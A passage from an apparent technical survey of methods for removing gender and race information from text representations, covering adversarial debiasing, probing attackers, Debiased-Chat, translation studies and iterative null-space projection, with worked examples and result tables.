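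Gonen and Goldberg predicted that this method would leave the clusters of male and female words in place, as hard debiasing does. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested the prediction with a version that updates the word vectors themselves. Kenna trained word2vec on the text of Kafka's *Metamorphosis* for 750 passes (epochs), then for another 750 with an adversary that predicted each word's component along the vector he − she. The table gives the results of two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, one of which clusters the 200 most biased words of each gender.

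| Vectors | Clusters match gender | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| After hard debiasing | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 66% | 0.431 |

So the prediction was wrong for these vectors, at least by these measures. An adversary that targets only the he–she component can apparently change more than that component, because the other words' vectors adjust as training continues. But this vocabulary has only 1,312 words, compared with about 26,000 in Gonen and Goldberg's. Kenna also didn't train the original vectors for the extra 750 epochs without an adversary, so some of the change may come from the longer training. The study didn't train an attacker or check that the vectors were still useful either. Clusters can dissolve because the vectors have lost gender information or because they have lost meaning, and these two tests don't distinguish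 between those causes.

### Attackers against encoders trained on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known test of whether an adversary's failure means that the information is gone. They used two collections of tweets. In the first, they used race labels inferred from the author's location and the words in the tweet, keeping only labels with a confidence above 80%. "Race" here therefore largely means dialect, which makes it unusually easy to detect in text. The second collection had 436 authors. The researchers took gender from names and photographs on LinkedIn profiles, and age group (18–34 or 35 and over) from birth dates or the year a degree began.

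The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word. It learned either to detect mentions of other users, as in the earlier experiment, or to predict sentiment, meaning whether the emojis the researchers had deleted from a tweet were positive or negative. The data contained equal numbers of every combination of task label and protected attribute, so storing the attribute would not help the encoder with either task, and guessing the attribute would be right half the time.

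For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, ending at 49.0% after 50 epochs. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The attacker's accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

The other combinations showed the same pattern:

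| Task and attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Attacker after it | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the leakage for gender. The adversary scored within half a point of chance for gender and age, so its score did not reflect this difference.

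Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary. The first was to enlarge its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For gender, the largest version cut the leakage from 8.5 percentage points to 5.4. For race, no larger adversary beat the original. For age, an adversary with 500 units cut the leakage from 7.3 points to 4.3, but one with 5,000 raised it to 10.2 points, more than with no adversary.

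Raising λ had equally erratic effects. A value of 1.5 reduced gender leakage to 4.9 points but increased race leakage to 7.4, which rose to 10.2 at λ = 3. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. The third approach used several adversaries with different starting weights. Five adversaries left leakage of 4.8 points for race, 4.1 for gender and 5.7 for age, the most consistent improvement of the three approaches. With ten, the network could not learn its main task. No setting removed the leakage completely or was best for every attribute.

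The researchers also skewed the sentiment data so that race and sentiment were correlated. Race leakage was then 23.5 points without an adversary and 10.6 with one. Every larger adversary they tried left more, between 13.8 and 19.4 points, while five adversaries together left 8.6.

Attackers could predict race even from the tweets used to train the encoder, which should not have been possible if the encoder had merely memorised how to hide race in them. The researchers also combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one and found that most of the leakage came from the recurrent network and less from the word vectors. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% with a leaky recurrent network and protected word vectors, and 59.3% with a protected recurrent network and leaky word vectors. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly tended to contain rarer words.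 These words appear in few training examples, so adversarial training rarely updates their vectors.

None of these checks directly tests whether the adversary failed to keep up with changes in the encoder. But an attacker with the same architecture succeeded on the same tweets, so the adversary's size cannot explain the whole difference. Training against an encoder that keeps changing must also contribute.

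### Do the attackers work on new authors?

An attacker can succeed by learning patterns that occur only in one collection of texts. If the men in a sample of 436 people happen to write about a particular football club, the club's name predicts gender in that sample and perhaps nowhere else. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues examined this possibility in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the mention experiments for gender and age, then applied the attackers to other texts. The original experiments had split the data at random, whereas they set aside 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data.

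| Test texts | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another Twitter collection | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

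On data from outside the original collection, most attackers did little better than guessing. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage in these experiments came from accidental correlations in one sample and would not bias the model's decisions about other people. They also asked 28 people to judge each writer's gender from tweets that the attackers had classified with the most confidence. The ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

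The criticism is strong for gender and age, but it has limits. After adversarial training, the attackers still performed above chance on new authors from the same collection, so they had learned more than the habits of individual people. The researchers also reused each attacker trained on the original tweets instead of training a new one on, for example, the vectors of blog posts. Their results show that the blogs did not share the pattern the attacker had learned, but the blogs' vectors may still have contained gender information.

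These results can't show whether adversarial training works, either. The attackers also failed on new collections when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so there was little general information about gender to remove. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point, calling their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training doesn't always remove what it targets.

The reply covers only two of the four original combinations, mention with gender and mention with age. It does not cover race or the sentiment task, so it does not address the figures of 49.0%, 56.0% and 59.7%. Those figures are also less open to the same objection, because the race corpus draws on 2.8 million users, which gives an attacker much less opportunity to exploit the habits of particular authors, and because dialect features recur across many people. However, the 166,000 additional tweets came from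 the same corpus, and nobody in this exchange tested the race attackers on another one.

### Gradient reversal in newer systems

Recent studies with separate attackers mostly agree with Elazar and Goldberg, including in fields other than text. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that even a linear attacker, logistic regression, recovered a considerable part of the attributes its adversary had targeted, though usually less as the adversary's weight increased. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used adversaries for gender, age and accent on vectors that represent voices. A larger λ reduced what linear attackers could recover of gender and accent, but nonlinear attackers still recovered demographic information. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 also made the vectors worse for recognising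 speakers, increasing the equal error rate (the error rate when false matches are as frequent as missed ones) from 23.8% to 29.2%.

Classifiers can often still predict gender after gendered words are deleted from the text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, represented synthetic CVs with nine pre-trained models, including two from OpenAI. Classifiers predicted gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies, and with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy after names, pronouns and titles were removed. Gradient reversal made the hiring scores fairer mainly for the original biographies. The researchers recommend using it in addition to deleting explicit cues, rather than instead of it.

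A language model computes a vector for every token of the prompt, so researchers must also choose which vector to give the adversary. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital records while an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector at the prompt's last token. The summaries kept their quality, and new attackers did only slightly better than chance on that vector. But they could still predict race substantially better from the average of the vectors at all the prompt's tokens. That remaining information could affect the generated text because the model can still draw on earlier tokens when it writes, as in the bedtime-story experiment.

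## Adversarial training of a dialogue generator

A chatbot needs some information about gender to refer to a woman as "she" and a man as "he". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, therefore tried to remove only prejudice. Their method, Debiased-Chat, trains a chatbot in which one recurrent network encodes a message and another generates the reply word by word. The method deals with the gender of the person a message is about, not the gender of the user.

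In one of their examples, the original chatbot answered a message about a man with "I'm sure he's going to be a great guest." When "she" replaced "he" in the message, the chatbot answered "I'm sure she's a little jealous." The researchers call "jealous" a biased gender feature, their term for insults, strongly emotional language and stereotyped words that go with one gender. Unbiased gender features are words that legitimately mark gender, such as "actress". In their view, a good reply keeps the unbiased features and drops the biased ones.

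### Splitting an utterance in two

No one can list every form of prejudice, so the researchers built a collection of utterances that should contain none and trained a network on it. They took utterances from Twitter and Reddit discussions of films and kept those with male words but no female words, or the reverse. They then deleted every utterance that an offensive-language classifier flagged, that expressed strong positive or negative sentiment, or that contained a word from a list of career and family words. This left 288,255 utterances from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit.

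An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to split each utterance into a gender vector h_g with 200 coordinates and a semantic vector h_s with 800. Its decoder needs both to rebuild the sentence. Two discriminators, which are classifiers trained alongside the autoencoder, determine where the gender information goes:

- D₁ predicts gender from h_g, and the autoencoder helps it succeed. Both minimise the cross-entropy L₁.
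- D₂ predicts gender from h_s, and the autoencoder tries to make it fail. D₂ minimises its own cross-entropy, while the autoencoder minimises L₂ = p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that D₂ gives to the two genders.

L₂ is zero when D₂ is certain, −0.325 when it gives one gender 90%, and −0.693 when it gives each 50%. Minimising L₂ therefore pushes D₂ towards even odds, the same goal that Roy and Boddeti chose for their encoder. (The paper prints L₂ with the opposite sign, which would reward certainty, but its explanation asks for even odds.)

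The autoencoder could satisfy both discriminators by putting the whole sentence into h_g. To prevent this, two more discriminators predict the utterance's other words, leaving out gender words and common function words. The autoencoder helps the one that reads h_s and hinders the one that reads h_g. With L₃ and L₄ for the losses on h_g and h_s, and L_rec for the reconstruction error, the total is

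L_rec + 10L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + 3L₄.

The training utterances supposedly contain no prejudice, so h_g should learn to hold only legitimate gender words. When the autoencoder later encodes a prejudiced reply, the prejudice should end up in h_s. This assumes that the split generalises to such replies, but the study tested it only on held-out utterances that had passed the filter.

### Training the chatbot

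The chatbot first learns from ordinary dialogues. Adversarial training then repeats three steps, with two new discriminators that read the chatbot's replies through the trained autoencoder:

1. The chatbot answers messages about men and women. The new D₂ learns to predict the gender in the message from the h_s of the reply.
2. The chatbot and the new D₁ minimise L_MLE + L₁ + L₂ together. L_MLE is the ordinary loss for predicting the reply that a person gave.
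3. The chatbot trains on dialogues whose messages contain no gender words, so that it does not forget how to hold a normal conversation.

If the chatbot insults women more often than men, D₂ can use the insults to predict gender, and L₂ penalises the chatbot. The penalty disappears when the chatbot insults both equally often, whether that rate is low or high. D₁ instead rewards replies whose legitimate gender words make the gender easy to recognise. Debiased-Chat therefore aims to hide gender only in the part of the reply that h_s captures.

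### Gradients through a choice of words

In step 2, the gradient has to pass from the discriminators back to the chatbot's weights, but sampling a word blocks it. Suppose the chatbot gives "great" a probability of 0.5, "jealous" 0.3 and "late" 0.2, and draws "jealous". If the probability of "jealous" rises to 0.301, the drawn word will almost always stay the same, and otherwise it will change to a different word. Because the word can't change by a small amount, it has no useful derivative. The text encoders in the previous section avoided this problem because the adversary received their vectors directly.

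Debiased-Chat uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for networks that make discrete choices. It starts from another way to draw a word. For each word i with probability πᵢ, draw a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and choose the word with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. This selects each word with exactly the right probability, and the randomness now comes from noise that does not depend on the model's weights. A softmax then replaces the choice of the largest value:

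yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

If the uniform draws for the three words above are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the sums log πᵢ + gᵢ are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, and "jealous" is selected because its sum is the largest. With the temperature τ at 1, the weights y are 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14. With τ at 0.3, they are 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. These weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through them. The next network receives a weighted average of the three word vectors instead of the vector of one word.

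At a high temperature, the output is a blend of words. Lowering the temperature brings it close to a real word but makes the gradients vary more widely from one sample to the next. Jang and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it. Liu and colleagues started at 1 and divided the temperature τ by 1.1 every 200 iterations until it fell below 0.3, which takes 2,600 iterations. The discriminators therefore train first on blends and only later on something close to the chatbot's actual replies.

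### The fairness test

The test came from an earlier study by the same group, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?* It uses pairs of messages that differ only in their gender words and compares the replies. A classifier counts offensive replies, and VADER, a sentiment tool that scores text from −1 to 1, counts those above 0.8 as positive and those below −0.8 as negative. The test also counts career and family words. For each measure, with means x̄ and sample variances S² over n messages per gender, it computes

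Z = (x̄_male − x̄_female) / √(S²_male/n + S²_female/n)

and calls the chatbot unfair if the p-value is below 0.05. Debiased-Chat faced 30,000 pairs from each dataset. The table gives the replies to male and female messages, in that order.

| Replies | Original chatbot | Debiased-Chat | p-value for Debiased-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, offensive | 17.5%, 22.3% | 12.8%, 13.3% | 0.083 |
| Twitter, positive | 12.2%, 4.6% | 3.3%, 2.9% | 0.008 |
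| Twitter, negative | 0.37%, 1.87% | 0.08%, 0.07% | 0.763 |
| Reddit, offensive | 21.3%, 27.3% | 17.4%, 17.8% | 0.157 |
| Reddit, positive | 0.34%, 0.24% | 0.75%, 0.77% | 0.451 |
| Reddit, negative | 0.05%, 0.18% | 0.03%, 0.03% | 0.639 |

On Twitter, the gap in positive replies shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 0.376 but remained statistically significant (standard error 0.141, Z = 2.66). The chatbot therefore failed one part of the test on new messages, even though the researchers had trained it until it passed the same kind of test on validation messages.

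The improvement on Twitter is large, but much of it comes from the chatbot producing fewer positive replies and fewer family and career words. Positive replies about men fell by almost three quarters. Family words in replies about women fell from 0.150 per reply to 0.004, and career words in replies about men fell from 0.0136 to 0.0006. When the chatbot hardly ever mentions work or family, the gap between men and women is small too. The test also compares only averages, so the chatbot could treat many individual pairs unequally as long as the differences cancelled out.

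Equal treatment of men and women does not guarantee inoffensive replies. One baseline, word embedding regularisation from *Does Gender Matter?*, adds the distance between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she" to the training loss. Once the two vectors are nearly identical, the chatbot receives practically the same input for the male and female versions of a message and gives practically the same reply. On Reddit, the rates for men and women were identical on every measure, but 48.1% of the replies to each gender were offensive, about twice the original chatbot's rate. The other baseline added a gender-swapped copy of each training dialogue that contained gender words. On Reddit, its gap in offensive replies was 14.6 points (38.3% for men and 52.9% for women), compared with 6.0 points for the original chatbot.

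Debiased-Chat gave more varied replies than either baseline, embedding regularisation or gender swapping. On Twitter, its distinct word pairs amounted to 3.46% of all words generated, compared with 2.90% for the original chatbot, 1.91% for embedding regularisation and 1.28% for gender swapping. On Reddit, the figure was 0.92% for Debiased-Chat and 0.51% for the original chatbot.

BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a human reply, changed little. For single words, they rose from 7.4% to 7.7% on Twitter and from 11.9% to 12.8% on Reddit. For three-word sequences on Twitter, they fell from 1.00% to 0.87%. BLEU is a weak test of conversation because a good reply may share no words with the human one. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings.

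### Gender in the semantic vector

Liu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the autoencoder's output. A linear classifier predicted gender from h_g with 97.1% accuracy on Twitter and 100.0% on Reddit. Accuracy from the semantic vector h_s, which should contain no gender information, was still 68.0% and 60.0%. They describe this as only slightly better than guessing and conclude that h_s excludes gender.

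That is too generous, at least for Twitter. If the test set had equal numbers of male and female utterances, the leakage would be 18 percentage points, about twice what Elazar and Goldberg found for race in their sentiment experiment, but the paper does not give those numbers. If 60% of the Reddit utterances were about men, always guessing "male" would do as well as the classifier. The classifier also had the same simple structure as the discriminator that the autoencoder had learned to defeat, so a nonlinear classifier might have found more leakage.

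This leakage also affects the training of the chatbot. The discriminator that takes h_s as input should respond only to prejudice. If h_s still contains traces of "she" or "actress", L₂ also penalises the chatbot for these words, while D₁ rewards it for them. The study did not train an attacker on the chatbot's replies or internal vectors after debiasing, so it does not show how much gender information they still contain outside h_g.

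### What the word lists let through

The method depends on the filter because any prejudice it misses enters the "unbiased" training data. The autoencoder can then learn to encode that prejudice as a legitimate gender feature, and D₁ would reward the chatbot for using it.

The career list includes "nurse" and "surgeon" but not "doctor" or "teacher", so the training data excludes utterances that call a woman a nurse but can include ones that call a man a doctor. Even "I'm sure she's a little jealous", the researchers' own example of bias, would probably stay in, because it contains no word from either list and is too mild to score below −0.8.

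The lists also remove too much. The family list contains "mother", "father", "wife" and "husband", so the autoencoder is never trained on these words, although the method should preserve gender words like these. In the list that assigns gender, "poet" and "hunter" count as male because their partners are "poetess" and "huntress". A message about a poet of unstated gender would therefore count as being about a man.

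The examples that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate their success show these effects. Debiased-Chat answered a message about a sick boy with "He is a very handsome man." When the same message was about a girl, it replied that it loved her and then said twice that "she is a beautiful woman". The researchers explain that the autoencoder had identified "handsome" and "beautiful" as unbiased gender features and that training encouraged the chatbot to use them. But neither reply addresses the illness, and both comment on the person's looks. Another pair of messages complained that someone wasn't cooking. The original chatbot insulted the woman, whereas Debiased-Chat declared its love for her and answered the message about the man with "I know right?"

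The fairness test can detect this kind of stereotype only through sentiment, because it uses the same lists and thresholds as the filter. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone with a different definition of bias can build a new corpus and retrain the system. But someone would first have to notice what the current lists miss.

### Adversarial debiasing in translation

Translation makes it easier to say which gender information a model should keep. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" refers to the developer, so a French translation should use the feminine form. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) fine-tuned Google's pre-trained T5 model to translate English into French and German. They trained an adversary to predict gender from the model's representation of the sentence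 and updated the model's weights with the projection rule of Zhang and colleagues. They defined gender either as a component along a gender direction or by the pronouns in the sentence.

They tested the models on WinoMT, a set of such sentences with equal numbers of men and women in stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in F1, a score lowered by both missed and mistaken identifications. The stereotype gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that go against them.

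| Model | Gender gap | Correct gender | Stereotype gap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no adversary | 18.8 | 53.5% | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| French, gender direction | 2.7 | 64.9% | 9.0 | 29.2 |
| French, pronouns | 4.8 | 62.9% | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| German, no adversary | 27.5 | 53.7% | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| German, gender direction | 2.4 | 72.7% | 7.3 | 31.5 |
| German, pronouns | 10.0 | 78.9% | 0.8 | 29.9 |

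The gender direction nearly closed the gap between men and women in both languages, but in German it made the model rely more on stereotypes. The models also chose the correct gender more often, which they could not have done if they had lost gender information. Fleisig and Fellbaum evaluated the translations and did not train a new attacker, so their results are evidence about the models' behaviour rather than about how much gender information was erased.

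In speech translation, the same approach made the output worse. "I am a young researcher" has a masculine and a feminine version in Italian, and a system can guess which to use from the speaker's voice. A voice can mislead, for example with transgender speakers, so in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023) wanted the system to follow a tag stating the speaker's gender instead. They used gradient reversal to remove gender from the speech representation.

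For models trained from scratch, accuracy on feminine forms fell from 84.0% to 70.9%, while accuracy on masculine forms rose from 92.7% to 93.2%. BLEU fell from 27.2 to 24.9. When the tag was "female" but the voice was male, accuracy dropped from 69.0% to 58.7%. For fine-tuned models, Gaido and colleagues suggest that the system relied less on the voice without relying more on the tag, and so defaulted to masculine forms, which were more common in its training data. Men spoke 70% of that data. Training from scratch also diverged unless λ was small.

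They did not test the speech representations with a new attacker, so it is unclear how much gender information the adversary removed. In a later study of systems without an adversary, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to read the speaker's gender from several translation models. Traditional encoder-decoder models contained this information, while newer models that connect a speech encoder to a text translation system did not. The newer models also defaulted more strongly to the masculine. The two kinds of model differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the earlier result that a model with less gender information can produce more biased text.

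### From GPT-2 to current language models

Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, added a trainable layer on top of GPT-2's context vectors. At every training step, a classifier q learns to predict from the vector at a random position whether a sentence mentions men or women more often. The new layer then minimises an estimate of the mutual information between gender and vector. In simplified form, the estimate is the average of log q for each sentence's gender given its own vector, minus the average given other sentences' vectors. If the vector contains no information about gender, the two averages are equal.

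This method generates no text during training, which avoids the problem of sampling words. Instead, it weights human-written sentences by how likely the debiased model is to produce them, relative to the original GPT-2. Generating suitable sentences would be slow because, by an earlier estimate, only 6.75% of GPT-2's sentences about occupations leaned towards one gender. The fairness loss can damage grammar, producing sentences like "She is known for his way of being a doctor". Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model to copy the original GPT-2's probabilities for gender words once a sentence had mentioned a gender.

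The output's score was the ratio of the rarer gender to the more common one in texts about occupations, where 1 means equal numbers. The average rose from 0.421 to 0.837. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 29.4 to 31.4. But the ratio measures only how often men and women appear, so it misses differences in how the text describes them. Like those of the translation studies, these results describe the output and don't show what a new attacker could recover from the vectors.

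Among more recent work on generators, the 2026 study of hospital summaries described above trained new attackers, but its protected attribute was race. Some "adversarial" methods do not use a classifier to detect a protected attribute. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) perturb a summariser's internal vectors in the direction that most increases its error, then train it to write the correct summary anyway. With this training, the BART model invented a nationality from a person's name in 1.76% of summaries, down from 5.61%, but they did not test for gender bias.

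Some current methods act on the output probabilities without an adversary. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) insert a stereotype into the prompt and train a small add-on to keep the model's next-word probabilities close to those without the stereotype. Their overview of existing methods includes null-space projection but not adversarial gender classifiers. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its counterpart, their method lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 59.1% to 55.6%, where 50% is ideal. Before any debiasing, Qwen3-4B scored 57.5% on the same test, even though it showed almost no bias when answering questions about ambiguous situations.

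## Iterative null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, edits existing vectors, as hard debiasing does, but learns from the data which directions to delete. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then deletes the direction the classifier uses. It repeats these steps on the edited vectors until no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. Researchers later applied the same projection to GPT-2's vectors during text generation.

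### One round of projection

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from the vectors. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector w.
2. Compute the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ has the entry wᵢwⱼ in row i and column j.
3. Replace every vector x by Px = x − (w·x)w.

The product w·x is the classifier's score for x, so the third step subtracts exactly the part of x that produced the score. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

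Px = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Every other vector also scores zero after projection, so the classifier gives the same answer for everyone. In two dimensions, the null space is the line through the origin perpendicular to w, and P moves each vector to the nearest point on that line.

### Why one round may not be enough

Suppose the data consist of two men with the vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 4), and two women with the vectors (−2, −1) and (−6, 2). A linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest gap between two groups, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with w is 2 for both men and −2 for both women.

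After the projection, all four vectors lie on one line. Along the direction (0.8, −0.6), the men are at 1 and −4 and the women at −1 and −6. A new classifier that labels everyone above −5 as male gets three of the four right. The men were further along this line on average before the projection too, but the first classifier did not have to use that pattern to separate the genders perfectly.

A second round deletes the direction (0.8, −0.6), and all four vectors become (0, 0). Gender is now guarded, but all other information is gone too. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is less drastic, but each round still lowers their rank, the number of independent directions in which they vary. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one direction, so vectors of rank r still have a rank of at least r − n after n rounds. The procedure must therefore end, at the latest when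 every vector is zero and there is nothing left to classify.

### Properties of the combined projection

A later round could in principle bring back what an earlier one deleted. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the classifiers have a convex loss and training starts from zero weights. Each step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. In the second round, all the training vectors already lie in the null space of w₁, so w₂ lies there too, which means that w₁·w₂ = 0. Multiplying the two projections gives

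P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

because the remaining term contains the factor w₂·w₁. The order of the rounds therefore makes no difference to the product, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and both classifiers score zero on the result. After n rounds, the whole method amounts to a single matrix, I − Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors, so the published code instead recomputes P from all the weight vectors after each round and applies it to the original data. This also gives a valid projection even when the weight vectors are not exactly at right angles.

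A second proof limits the damage to the distances between vectors. If d is the distance between x and x′ before a round and d_P the distance after it, then

|d − d_P| ≤ |w·x − w·x′|.

In the example, the two men have the same score and are 5 apart both before and after the first round. The man at (2, 1) and the woman at (−2, −1) have scores that differ by 4, and the distance between them shrinks from 4.47 to 2. But the bound applies only to a single round, and the losses add up over dozens or hundreds of rounds.

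Neither proof shows that gender will be unpredictable in new data. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the method assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to.

### Thirty-five rounds on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They used the component along he − she to select the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, and added 7,500 neutral words. This direction only supplied the labels, and the classifiers could find any other direction that predicted them.

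Before the projection, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased test words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%. To test whether the drop came only from deleting more directions than hard debiasing does, the researchers compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked directions, which were the differences between the words in each pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after deleting the ten learned directions and 80.7% after deleting the ten hand-picked ones. People evidently think of pairs like "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" but miss many of the less obvious patterns that a classifier can use.

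Nonlinear attackers gave contradictory results. The small neural network mentioned earlier still reached 85.0% accuracy, but a nonlinear SVM like the one Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. Testing only the SVM would have suggested that INLP removes nonlinear traces as well.

The two large clusters of male and female words disappeared, but the words' neighbours changed less. For professions, the neighbour correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734. This is compatible with linear guarding, because words with the same bias can form many small groups scattered through the space. No single boundary then separates male from female words, but each word still has neighbours with the same bias. As with the clusters after hard debiasing, some of this reflects subject matter. For example, "chemist" may be close to other professions that were originally male-biased because they are all scientific.

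The projected vectors also agreed better with people's judgements of how similar two words are. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on SimLex-999, a standard set of rated word pairs, and also rose on three other tests. The improvement is surprising because projection can only remove information. The researchers suggested that many words have a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but they did not test this explanation.

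### Up to 300 rounds on biographies

The second experiment tested whether a program is fairer when it uses projected vectors. It used 393,423 biographies from the *Bias in Bios* data and a linear classifier that predicts one of 28 professions. The researchers represented each biography in three ways: by counting its words, by adding up its FastText word vectors, and by running it through BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. They then applied INLP and trained the profession classifier on the projected vectors.

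They changed the algorithm to train the gender classifier on a single randomly chosen profession in each round, because guarding gender across all biographies does not guard it among nurses alone. Over many rounds, this pushes gender towards being guarded within every profession. But guarding gender overall can conflict with guarding it within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, for a yes-or-no task whose labels are associated with the protected attribute, vectors cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label unless they lose all linear information about the task.

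The TPR gap in the table is the root mean square over the 28 professions, which gives large gaps extra weight. The last column is the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women. Each cell gives the value before and after INLP.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.894, 0.670 |
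| FastText | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.896, 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 | 0.883, 0.470 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. BERT's standard vectors have 768 coordinates, so 300 rounds delete well over a third of the directions. INLP also did better than deleting names and pronouns from the biographies. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did that, the correlation with the share of women was still 0.71 with word vectors. INLP reduced it to 0.425 with those words left in.

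The gap did not close, and Ravfogel and colleagues say their method tends to correlate with such fairness measures but is not designed to ensure them. Users also choose how many rounds to run. In a related test on tweets, where sentiment correlated strongly with race, the first 180 rounds narrowed the gap considerably and reduced accuracy only slightly, while further rounds reduced both the gap and accuracy more steeply.

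When biographies are represented as word counts, one can see which words the projection P affects. Since W(Px) = (WP)x, projecting a biography x has the same effect as multiplying the profession classifier's weights W by P, so one can compare the new weights with the old ones word by word. The weights of gender-biased words changed 1.23 times as much as those of the average word. The words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also "specializes", "english" and the comma, probably because of accidental correlations in the data.

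*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tested INLP on the same biographies with stronger attackers, neural networks with five hidden layers. It compared INLP and several other methods with a new nonlinear method. With BERT vectors, INLP was among the methods that either lost much more accuracy on professions than the new method or left considerably more gender information.

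### A single projection along the difference of means

An SVM's direction w depends only on the vectors at the edges of the two groups, where the gap is, even though the vectors further inside usually make up most of the data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is why INLP needs so many rounds. The paper's alternative, Mean Projection, uses every vector. It sets w to the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector, scales it to length 1 and projects once, which makes the two averages identical.

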